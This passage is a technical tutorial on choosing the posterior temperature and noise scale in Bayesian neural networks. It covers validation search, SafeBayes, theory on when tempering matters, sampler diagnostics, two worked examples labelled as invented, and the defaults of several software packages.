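For a classifier the constant depends on the weights, so the normalised model has a different posterior from the tempered one. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, therefore reject giving T a prior and inferring it from the training data, and use held-out data instead. (The learning rate in this literature is 1/T, the power on the likelihood.)

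### Validation search

The standard method is to hold out some data, run inference at several temperatures spaced evenly on a log scale, and keep the T with the lowest held-out NLL. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then T, and only then trying other simple prior families. One can also search over T and the prior together. Laves, Tölle and colleagues did this for tasks such as tomographic reconstruction in *Posterior Temperature Optimization in Variational Inference for Inverse Problems*. They used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new setting based on the results so far.

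The result depends heavily on the noise variance used in the predictions. Suppose we estimate a constant from 100 observations with a flat prior. The posterior mean is the sample average and the posterior variance is Tσ²/100. If the real noise has standard deviation r, the NLL is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, 1.01r². The table gives the T that makes them equal.

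| Assumed σ | Real noise r | Best T, predicting with σ² | Best T, predicting with Tσ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 304 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column is r²/σ², which is the T that gives the posterior the right width. At T = 304 the posterior standard deviation is 1.74, although the sample average is typically off by only 0.2. The extra width makes up for missing noise. In the last row σ² is too large, so any posterior width makes the predictions worse and the search picks the lowest temperature on the grid.

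This may be one reason Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, often found the coldest temperature to be best. In their experiments, warmer posteriors that improved calibration also reduced accuracy. They use a theoretical bound to argue that T does more than correct a wrong prior or likelihood, so the noise explanation is probably incomplete.

Even when σ is right, the best T varies between data sets. In the first row, the best T is 100e²/σ², where e is the error of the data set's average. It averages 1 across data sets but is below 1 in 68% of them. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use a similar example to argue that T = 1 need not be best for a correct model. That is true of a single data set, but T = 1 is still the best value to fix in advance.

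### Estimating T during training

Ng and colleagues avoid a grid search by estimating T before any sampling. They use the normalised tempered model, which is a Gaussian with variance Tσ² in regression and the sharpened softmax in classification. They maximise its likelihood over the weights and log(1/T) together, using ordinary stochastic gradient training. They compute the likelihood on validation data about 20 times during training and keep the T that gave the highest value. They then run a Langevin sampler with momentum once on the cold posterior at that T.

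For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, finding T took 35 minutes and sampling took 327. Sampling at ten temperatures in a grid would take 3,270 minutes, about nine times as long as both steps together. The table shows test results averaged over five runs, with squared errors in thousandths of the target variance.

| Data set and score | SGD | T = 1 | Estimated T | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
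| Concrete, squared error | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
| Energy, squared error | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval, squared error | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.05% | 99.28% | 99.38% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

The estimate matches the grid closely on the images and is slightly worse in regression. The regression results are weak evidence about temperature itself, because the experiments fixed σ² at 0.1 for every data set. That value is about right for the concrete data, where T = 1 did as well as the grid. But it is about 60 times the squared error on the energy data and 3,000 times that on the naval data, and cooling helped on both. A better σ might have made cooling unnecessary there.

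On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the estimate of 1/T averaged 10.4 with a standard error of 9.5. Five positive numbers can have this mean and standard error only if one of them is at least 45 and the other four average less than 2. So T was about 0.02 in one run and not far from 1 in the others, yet the accuracy had a standard error of only 0.2 points. The score seems almost flat over this range. With augmentation, 1/T averaged 12.8 (a T of about 0.08) with a standard error of 3.1.

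Like other estimates from training residuals, this one is vulnerable to overfitting. The gradient for T comes from the training data, and validation data are used only to decide when to stop, so T will be too low if the network overfits before the best validation check. The supporting theory covers only linear regression, where the estimate approximately maximises a lower bound on the held-out log-likelihood. The choice of predictive distribution also matters, since the tempered model predicted better than the original one in regression and on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

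### SafeBayes and warm posteriors

Statisticians who study misspecification usually raise T above 1. Grünwald and van Ommen did so in the example from the previous section, where half of the observations have no noise and the ordinary posterior fits the noise in the rest.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses T by predicting the observations one at a time:

1. Pick a grid of temperatures. Theirs has 25 values from 1 to 256.
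2. For each T, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Compute the NLL of the next observation under each parameter setting in that posterior, and average these NLLs.
4. Add up the averages over all observations, and choose the T with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the NLLs of single samples, whereas ordinary validation scores the averaged prediction. Choosing T by ordinary validation gave a value near 1 and did not help. Leave-one-out cross-validation also failed with the NLL but worked with squared error.

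The NLL fails here because the averaged prediction can score well even when its mean is wrong. After 50 observations, the predicted variance at the origin was far below the best shared variance, so the NLL was very good on the noiseless half of the data, which outweighed the poor fit elsewhere. After about 90 observations, the averaged prediction had beaten the best single parameter setting by more than 30 nats, although its squared error was about three times as large. If the model and prior were right, the averaged prediction would beat a parameter setting drawn from the prior by K nats with probability at most exp(−K), which is about 10⁻¹³ for K = 30. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a large gain hypercompression. A single parameter setting has one noise variance for all inputs, so it cannot gain this advantage, and the score in step 3 removes it.

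In their main experiment, only four of 50 candidate inputs affected the target. Ordinary Bayes predicted badly until the sample was large, and with 100 candidate inputs it needed an even larger sample to recover. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as ordinary Bayes did on data without the noiseless points, which is about the best one can expect when half of the observations carry almost no information.

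SafeBayes is hard to apply to neural networks. With 100 observations and 25 temperatures it needs 2,500 posteriors, which takes little computation only when the posterior has a formula. Its grid also has no temperatures below T = 1, so SafeBayes could not have found a cold posterior effect. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like it. They also found that ordinary Bayes works if σ is fixed well above the best shared value, because the predicted variance can then never fall below σ², which rules out hypercompression.

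### Inferring T from held-out data

Lee and colleagues put a prior on T and update it on calibration data held out from the parameter posterior. They score a temperature in two ways. Product calibration multiplies the predictive densities of the individual calibration points and suits prediction. Pooled calibration uses the joint density of all the points, assuming that one parameter setting generated them. With many calibration points, pooled calibration favours the T whose posterior gives the most density to the best parameter setting.

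In the second row of the first table, σ is 1 and the real noise is 2. With plenty of calibration data, product calibration gives a T of about 304, while pooled calibration gives values that average 4 over repeated data sets. A T of 304 is useless for parameter intervals, but it gives the better NLL for predicting new observations with σ² as the noise variance. Correcting σ would be better still.

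The result is a distribution over T, which shows how uncertain T remains when the calibration set is small. The same calculation can jointly infer other settings of the loss, such as one that limits the influence of outliers. Lee and colleagues report better predictions than ordinary Bayes on simulated data, and near-optimal settings in a text-analysis problem. For one or two such settings, they estimate the densities from posterior samples on a grid, so the method takes about as much computation as validation search. They did not test it on neural networks.

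### Guarantees for a T chosen from data

Most theory assumes that T is fixed before seeing the data, but the 2026 results from Ray and colleagues allow it to depend on the data in any way. The researchers first simulated the temperatures that common methods produce, using a regression with up to 5,000 observations and three inputs, one of which the misspecified model leaves out.

| Method | Behaviour of T as the data grow |
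|---|---|
| Leave-one-out squared error, SafeBayes | Settles near a constant |
| Leave-one-out NLL, misspecified model | Grows roughly in proportion to n |
| Leave-one-out NLL or a single train–test split, in some settings | Is zero with a probability that does not vanish |

The growth in proportion to n has the same cause as the 304 in the earlier table. The model assumes a noise variance of 1, the missing input adds another 1 to the variance, and the search widens the posterior to account for the extra variance.

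Their theorems give conditions under which such a choice is safe. The thresholds n and √n from their ridge regression example hold in general. If T grows more slowly than n, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and if T grows more slowly than √n, the posterior mean also becomes equivalent to that estimate. If T goes to zero, the posterior collapses onto the estimate. Leave-one-out NLL under misspecification therefore falls outside the guarantees, since its T grows about as fast as n. The SafeBayes result deserves some caution, because the simulation used a version that Grünwald and van Ommen had found to be worse than their other three. All the theorems assume a fixed number of parameters and a growing data set, so they give no guarantee for a network with more weights than data points.

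### When T stops mattering

The theorem of McLatchie and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that tempering the likelihood hardly changes predictions in large samples has three conditions:

- T stays within a fixed range that excludes zero and infinity. An extension lets it grow more slowly than n.
- Near the best parameter setting, a small change in the parameters changes the predictions only slightly.
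- The posterior concentrates around that setting as n grows, and the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to it.

Under these conditions, whether or not the model is correct, every tempered posterior gives almost the same predictions as the maximum-likelihood fit, so tuning the temperature has little effect. Tempering cannot repair the calibration of a misspecified model in large samples, because the maximum-likelihood fit is itself miscalibrated.

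In a simulation with Gaussian data, cross-validation on small samples mostly chose T = 0 or T = ∞, though T = ∞ became rarer as the samples grew. T = 0 puts an infinite power on the likelihood. If a search has any chance of choosing it, the estimated power has infinite variance, so the value the search finds means little. T still matters in small samples. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives five tails in a row, which happens about 1% of the time, the maximum-likelihood fit (T = 0) predicts tails with certainty, and any T above zero does better. In a similar simulation, T still affected predictions with 100 observations.

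The third condition fails for networks with more weights than data. In the earlier model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with N(0, 1) priors and σ = 0.1, unlimited data, all at the input (1, 1), would fix w₁ + w₂ exactly but carry no information about w₁ − w₂, so the posterior would never shrink to a point. The table shows the expected NLL, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, with σ² as the predictive noise variance.

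| Target distribution | NLL at (1, 1) | NLL at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | −0.88 | 1.08 |
| Tempered likelihood, T = 0.01 | −0.88 | 1.08 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.01 | −0.88 | 15.8 |

T makes no difference with a tempered likelihood, even though the posterior does not concentrate, but with a cold posterior it makes a large difference at the unfamiliar input, however much data there is at (1, 1). Most deep learning experiments use the cold posterior, which the theorem does not cover.

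Networks also have many directions that the data constrain weakly, and there T matters under both kinds of tempering. A formula from singular learning theory, which Ng and colleagues bring to this question, shows how. For large n, the expected held-out NLL of the cold posterior exceeds that of the best single setting by about

[λT + ν(1 − T)] / n

Here λ is the learning coefficient from an earlier section, and ν is the singular fluctuation, which depends on T and measures how much the log-likelihoods vary over the posterior. In an ordinary well-specified model with d parameters, λ and ν both equal d/2, so T cancels, which agrees with McLatchie and colleagues. In a network λ and ν can differ, and the formula implies that cooling to a given T helps if ν at that T is smaller than λ. Nobody knows how ν depends on T in a network, but the term is not negligible if λ/n is near the 0.12 nats estimated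 earlier for an image classifier.

The measured effects are also large. On augmented CIFAR-10, Ng and colleagues gained 4.4 points of accuracy by cooling the posterior of a network with 273,000 weights. The network was trained on 50,000 images, which is still a small sample by the theorem's standard. *Priors Matter* (2025) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the agent starts with very little data.

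McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are "never met in Bayesian neural networks", but suggest that they have proved the cold posterior effect to be a general phenomenon. They actually prove that the curve of predictive performance against T is flat. This resembles the flat stretch that experiments find at very low temperatures, but it does not explain why T = 1 performs worse.

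### A check that cannot see the temperature

A posterior predictive check simulates data from the fitted model and tests whether they resemble the real data. Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing the highest temperature T at which the posterior passes such a check. Their check compares the log-likelihood of a simulated data set under the parameters that generated it with the log-likelihood of the real data under the posterior mean. The p-value is the probability that the simulated data have the lower log-likelihood, and T passes if the p-value is at least 0.1.

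Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this cannot work in the Gaussian linear model. Suppose that σ is known and the prior on the weights is flat. The simulated residuals, squared, summed and divided by σ², follow a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, whatever weights the posterior supplies. The posterior mean is the least-squares fit at every T. The p-value is therefore

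P(χ²ₙ > RSS/σ²)

which does not contain T. With 80 observations and RSS/σ² = 77, it is 0.57 at every temperature. If σ were half as large, the ratio would be 308 and every temperature would fail. The check tests σ, and T plays no part in it.

When σ is unknown and has the standard uninformative prior, RSS also cancels. The p-value then depends on T, the number of observations and the number of weights, but not on the data. The chosen T can therefore be calculated before any data are collected, and it is usually the highest value on the grid. In simulations with 80 observations and three weights, the chosen T was 10. The 90% prediction intervals then covered 97% to 99% of new values and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those obtained by choosing T on held-out data.

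The exact result holds only for Gaussian noise and a flat or uninformative prior. With a proper Gaussian prior, the posterior mean changes with T, and so does the p-value. Neural network priors are informative in most directions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Le points out that the dependence on T then reflects tension between the prior and the data rather than a wrong likelihood. The check would mainly detect a posterior mean that underfits.

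### Why one literature goes warm and the other cold

Proofs that a posterior concentrates on the best parameter setting usually need a condition on the likelihood. Let w* be the best setting. According to Ng and colleagues, the condition is that for every w

average of [p(y | x, w) / p(y | x, w*)]^(1/T) ≤ 1

where the average is over real data. At T = 1 it holds automatically if the model is right, because the average is then the integral of p(y | x, w), which is 1. A misspecified model may need a larger T.

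We can work this out for Gaussian noise. Let the model assume σ while the real noise is Gaussian with standard deviation r, and let Δ be the difference between the outputs for w and w* at some input. The average is then

exp[(Δ²/(2Tσ²)) × (r²/(Tσ²) − 1)]

which is at most 1 when T ≥ r²/σ². If the real noise is larger than the model assumes, T has to be above 1. If the noise is half as large as assumed, the condition still holds at T = 0.25. In the example with noiseless points this gives T = 2, as in the previous section. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments showed posterior samples disagreeing sharply at about this temperature and below.

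The same formula can therefore give a temperature above or below 1. Warm posteriors suit models that underestimate the noise in some of the data, which is common with small, noisy data sets and simple models. Image benchmarks may be the opposite case, discussed earlier, where a softmax classifier assumes too much label noise and a cold posterior is the natural correction.

The two literatures also score results differently. Papers on misspecification typically check whether intervals have the right coverage, or whether the posterior concentrates on the best single parameter setting. Deep learning papers score averaged predictions, mostly by NLL and accuracy. An average over different parameter settings can predict better than any one of them, so forcing the posterior to concentrate can worsen the NLL. Grünwald and van Ommen accept this and, even in their own example, recommend ordinary Bayes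 at T = 1 to anyone who cares only about NLL.

Even when the goal is clear, no method is reliable under severe misspecification. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes a comparison by Wu and Martin in which none of the data-driven methods they tried worked in every case. The method that did well on coverage was one Syring and Martin designed for that purpose. Ng and colleagues consider it impractical for modern networks because it requires repeated posterior computations.

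## A procedure for setting noise scale and temperature

A wrong σ, a faulty sampler and a bad prior can each make a colder posterior look better than T = 1. The procedure below tests for them one at a time, starting with the checks that take the least computation.

1. Standardise the inputs and targets, and write the energy as a sum over data points. Every later number then has a known scale.
2. Draw functions from the prior and compare their spread with the targets and with σ. This needs no inference, so a bad prior shows up before any long run.
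3. Fix σ from repeated measurements, or learn it with the weights. Otherwise the temperature may end up correcting σ.
4. Run at T = 1 and check the sampler, because a colder setting can hide its errors.
5. Vary T in both directions, and score each value by NLL on validation data.
6. Report σ, s², T and the kind of tempering, since no one can reconstruct the target distribution without all four.

### The energy and the prior

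Two tests catch most of the scaling mistakes described earlier. The first compares the energy on the data with the energy on two copies of the data. The likelihood part should double, apart from rounding, and the prior part should stay the same. The second averages the minibatch gradients over one full pass at fixed weights. The result should equal the full-data gradient, including the prior's contribution.

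The prior check is to draw a few hundred weight settings from the prior and run the training inputs through each network. Standardised targets have a variance of 1, which is the variance of the true function plus σ², so drawn functions with a standard deviation near 1 are reasonable. If their standard deviation is 0.05 and σ is 0.3, data simulated from the model would be almost pure noise.

The spread depends on the architecture as well as on s². In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) ran full-batch HMC on four observations with a three-layer network of width 128. Adding layers or units increased the spread of the predictions. Raising the prior variance from 0.1 to 10 increased the spread between the observations, while raising the noise variance over the same range made the network miss the observations.

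For a classifier, it helps to examine each network drawn from the prior separately. When Wenzel and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over 100 draws from their N(0, 1) prior, the result was close to uniform, even though the individual networks strongly favored particular classes.

### Settling σ

The estimators in an earlier section apply here, and two bounds on σ catch gross errors. σ should be no larger than the root-mean-square error of a well-trained network on held-out data, because that error includes the noise, and no smaller than the instrument's known measurement noise.

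### Checking the sampler at T = 1

Samplers with momentum provide two thermometers. For a group of d weights with momenta pⱼ and masses mⱼ, they are

kinetic temperature = (1/d) Σⱼ pⱼ²/mⱼ

configurational temperature = (1/d) Σⱼ wⱼ ∂U/∂wⱼ

Both average to T in a correct simulation. For the second, this follows from integrating by parts against the density exp(−U/T). If the code uses U/n and a temperature of 1/n, both should average to 1/n.

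The kinetic temperature of a group of d weights in a single sample follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, scaled by T/d. At T = 1, 99% of samples should fall between 0.76 and 1.28 for a group of 200 weights, and between 0.22 and 2.52 for a group of 10. A value of 2 is therefore cause for concern in the larger group but normal in the smaller one.

Wenzel and colleagues also ran their sampler without one or both of its safeguards, the shrinking step sizes and the rescaled momentum. The table shows the text classifier's results at T = 1. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task.

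| Shrinking steps | Rescaled momentum | Kinetic temperatures inside the 99% range | Average configurational temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 0.99 | 82% |
| No | Yes | 49% | 0.99 | 74% |
| Yes | No | 76% | 1.01 | 51% |
| No | No | 38% | 1.01 | 50% |

The configurational temperature was almost perfect in all four runs, including two that learned nothing, probably because the prior alone determines most weights in a large network. For such a weight, the measured quantity is w²/s², which averages 1 even if the sampler samples the few influential weights badly. Averaging over the whole network therefore hides failures that measuring each layer separately might reveal.

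Accuracy can hide failures too. Without either safeguard, the image classifier's sampler ran at far too high a temperature, yet accuracy fell by only 1.3 points while the NLL rose by about 40%.

A trapped chain can pass both tests, so the next step is to run at least three or four chains from different starting points and compute R̂ for the predictions at validation inputs. If this R̂ is high, the chains need longer runs or a better sampler. A high R̂ for some weights is acceptable as long as the predictions agree across chains.

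The number of early samples to discard is also worth checking. Izmailov and colleagues recomputed their scores after discarding different numbers of early HMC samples. The text classifier's scores showed no trend, so discarding 10 would have been enough, but the image classifier's scores improved slowly until about 50 were discarded.

The last check uses data drawn from the model itself:

1. Draw a weight setting from the prior. If the model learns σ, draw σ from its prior too.
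2. Generate targets at the real training inputs, including the noise, and generate test targets in the same way.
3. Run the usual inference code at several temperatures, and record the test NLL at each.
4. Repeat with new draws, and average the results.

T = 1 should have the lowest average NLL, though single data sets will vary. If a colder setting is clearly better on average, the fault is in the sampler, the approximation or the code. For example, code that averages the squared errors instead of summing them will fail this test. If T = 1 is best on the simulated data but not on the real data, the most likely cause is the prior or the likelihood. A large network can be harder to sample on real data than on simulated data, so the other checks are still necessary.

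### Varying the temperature

A grid of T values such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 is wide enough to start with, but it should be extended if the best value is at either end. The prior should stay fixed. The temperature diagnostics need rechecking at each T, since minibatch noise can keep a sampler's actual temperature well above a low target.

Even for a perfect Gaussian model, the validation NLL of a single point has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the average over 100 points has a standard error of 0.07, which is often larger than the difference between temperatures. Comparing two temperatures point by point removes most of this noise, because the same points have high NLL under both.

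If the network will be used on unfamiliar inputs, the temperatures need a separate score on those inputs. The best temperature there may be different, and it is hard to predict whether it will be higher or lower. Cooling helped HMC on corrupted images, but on inputs unlike the training data it badly hurt the linear model from an earlier section. When several temperatures score about the same, the one closest to 1 is the safest choice.

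If the best T is far from 1, it is worth checking the setup before adopting that value. In regression with a fixed σ, the check is to re-estimate σ. In image classification, it is to repeat the comparison without data augmentation. With mean-field inference, it is to compare against HMC on a small version of the problem, if possible. If a temperature other than 1 still does best, the final step is to use it and report it.

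The report should also say whether the predictions use σ² or Tσ² as the noise variance, and how the code counts augmented copies. For classifiers, it should say whether predictions use the plain or the sharpened softmax.

### A small regression

This example uses invented data and results. The task is to predict the strength of concrete from eight ingredients. There are 800 rows for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The strengths have a standard deviation of 17 megapascals (MPa). The network has one hidden layer of 50 tanh units and 501 weights.

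An N(0, 1) prior on every weight fails the prior check. For a typical standardised input, functions drawn from the prior have a standard deviation of about 6.2, while the targets have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the hidden layer's contribution to the output by √50 reduces the functions' standard deviation to 1.3. The prior on each weight stays N(0, 1), which keeps the sampler's settings simple.

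Repeated tests of the same mix differ by a standard deviation of 2 MPa, or 0.12 in standardised units. An ordinary network has a held-out error of 0.28, so σ should lie between these values. The model learns σ, with a Gamma prior of shape 2 and rate 0.05 on the precision. Even with zero residuals, this prior allows σ to fall to about 0.01, which is too low a limit to matter.

Izmailov and colleagues recommend an HMC trajectory length of π/2 times the prior standard deviation, which is 1.57 here. With a step size of 0.005, that takes 314 steps. Four chains have an acceptance rate of 85%. R̂ is below 1.01 for every validation prediction. It reaches 1.6 for some weights, which is acceptable. T = 1 gives the lowest average NLL over 20 data sets drawn from the model.

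The learned σ is 0.24, or 4.1 MPa. Cooling or warming the whole posterior gives these validation scores:

| T | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation NLL | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The point-by-point difference between T = 0.3 and T = 1 has a standard error of 0.01, so there is no reason to cool the posterior. The report would give a learned σ of 0.24 (4.1 MPa), a prior variance of 1 with the output scaled by 1/√50, and T = 1.

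If σ had stayed fixed at 1, a search over tempered likelihoods with predictive noise variance Tσ² would have settled near T = 0.06. This is approximately the noise variance, 0.24², but it would have looked like a cold posterior effect.

### An image classifier

This example is also invented. The training set has 20,000 photographs in ten classes, augmented with random crops and flips. The model is a 20-layer convolutional network, and Langevin dynamics with momentum samples its weights.

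There is no σ to set. In the prior check, a typical network drawn from the prior assigns 97% of the photographs to the same class. Scaling the prior variance to each layer's width barely helps, as Wenzel and colleagues also found. The prior is therefore a known weakness, and it would not be surprising if the best temperature were below 1.

At T = 1, the configurational temperature is between 0.97 and 1.05 in every layer except the last, where it is 1.4. Halving the step size twice lowers that to 1.08. Three chains agree on most predictions. The test on simulated data uses the same sampler code but a much smaller network, because the full network's prior would produce data sets with almost identical labels. T = 1 performs best in this test.

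| T on the whole posterior | NLL, ordinary photographs | NLL, blurred and noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.04 |

Without augmentation, the NLL on ordinary photographs is 0.45 at T = 1 and 0.52 at T = 0.1. Cooling therefore helps mostly because of the augmentation. Augmentation with cooling gives the best score, so the sensible choice is to keep both and set T to 0.1. T = 0.03 does equally well on ordinary photographs but worse on the damaged ones.

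The last check is the sampler's actual temperature. With the temperature set to 0.1, the diagnostics measure 0.13 because minibatch noise raises it. The report should give both temperatures and the prior variance. It should also state that the whole posterior was cooled, that the likelihood used a plain softmax, and that each photograph was randomly augmented once per pass through the data.

### Where to spend the tuning effort

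Koermer and Klein measured how strongly each of seven settings affects mean-field variational inference. For each of two simple regression functions, they trained 750 small networks with different combinations of the settings. They then estimated the share of the variation in the scores due to each setting alone, and the share due to it in total, including its interactions with the others.

| Setting | Share on its own | Share including interactions |
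|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 12–23% | 69–81% |
| Weight on the KL term | 1–9% | 18–46% |
| Prior standard deviation | 1–5% | 36–61% |

The ranges cover both functions and two scores, the squared error and a score for prediction intervals. Because most of the effect comes from interactions, tuning one setting at a time can miss good combinations. Koermer and Klein recommend tuning several settings together by random search or Bayesian optimisation, giving priority to the learning rate.

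The smallest KL weight in the study, 0.1, gave the best average scores. This is likelihood tempering at T = 0.1 with the noise variance set to its true value, so a wrong σ cannot explain the preference. The preference is consistent with the excess variance of mean-field inference. However, the averages include many runs with poor learning rates, and a stronger likelihood may have helped those runs fit the data before training ended. The study did not vary σ, so it does not show how sensitive the results are to that choice.

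Li, Rudner and Wilson varied σ in networks that guided Bayesian optimisation. On three synthetic problems, a low noise variance and a high prior variance tended to find the best values after 100 evaluations, but no single setting was best on every problem. Good search results don't prove that the intervals were calibrated, because a search may benefit from a model that is too uncertain between observations.

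### Defaults in current packages

Laplace, a PyTorch library for the Laplace approximation, sets the noise scale σ, the prior precision (1/s²) and the temperature to 1 by default. For standardised targets, σ = 1 means the noise accounts for all the variance. The library's main tuning function adjusts only the prior precision, so σ stays at 1 unless the user changes it. The library can also differentiate the marginal likelihood with respect to σ, which lets the user learn σ.

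The same function offers a grid search on validation data, which by default scores regression by squared error. With the library's linearised predictions, the predicted mean is the trained network's output whatever the prior precision, so the squared error is the same at all 100 grid points and can't be used to choose between them. Passing NLL as the loss avoids this. The variance returned for regression excludes observation noise, so the user also has to add σ² before computing the NLL.

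The Laplace package applies temperature to the likelihood alone, while the *posteriors* library from Normal Computing applies it to the whole log posterior, so T = 0.1 gives different targets in the two packages. With the averaged log posterior that *posteriors* recommends, a cold posterior at T = 0.1 requires setting the temperature to 0.1/n.

Parameter names can also mislead. In Normal Computing's *SGHMC*, a sampler with momentum, sigma sets the scale of the momentum and defaults to 1. It does not affect the assumed observation noise, which the user must put into the log posterior. Normal Computing also advises leaving out the prior's normalising constant. This is harmless while s is fixed, but if training optimises s, omitting the constant lets s grow without limit.

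Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, use a N(0, 1) prior on every weight by default, which can be far too wide even for a network with 50 hidden units, as the concrete example showed. Each chain starts from a separately trained network and takes 50,000 warm-up steps, then 10,000 sampling steps. The method has no accept step and limits the simulation's energy error by tuning the step size, so a run is worth repeating with a stricter error limit to see whether the predictions change.

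The Python package bde, described in its *User Guide*, implements this method for tabular data. It supports only fully connected networks and uses the full data set at every step, so minibatch noise can't unintentionally raise the temperature.

The older package pysgmcmc sensibly standardises inputs and outputs by default, but its weight-prior code divides the log prior by the number of weights. If the likelihood keeps its full strength, the prior standard deviation for a network with 500 weights is about 22 times what the user intended. Running the sampler with the likelihood switched off would reveal this, because the samples should then have a standard deviation of s. Drawing functions from the stated prior would not, because the sampler uses a different prior.
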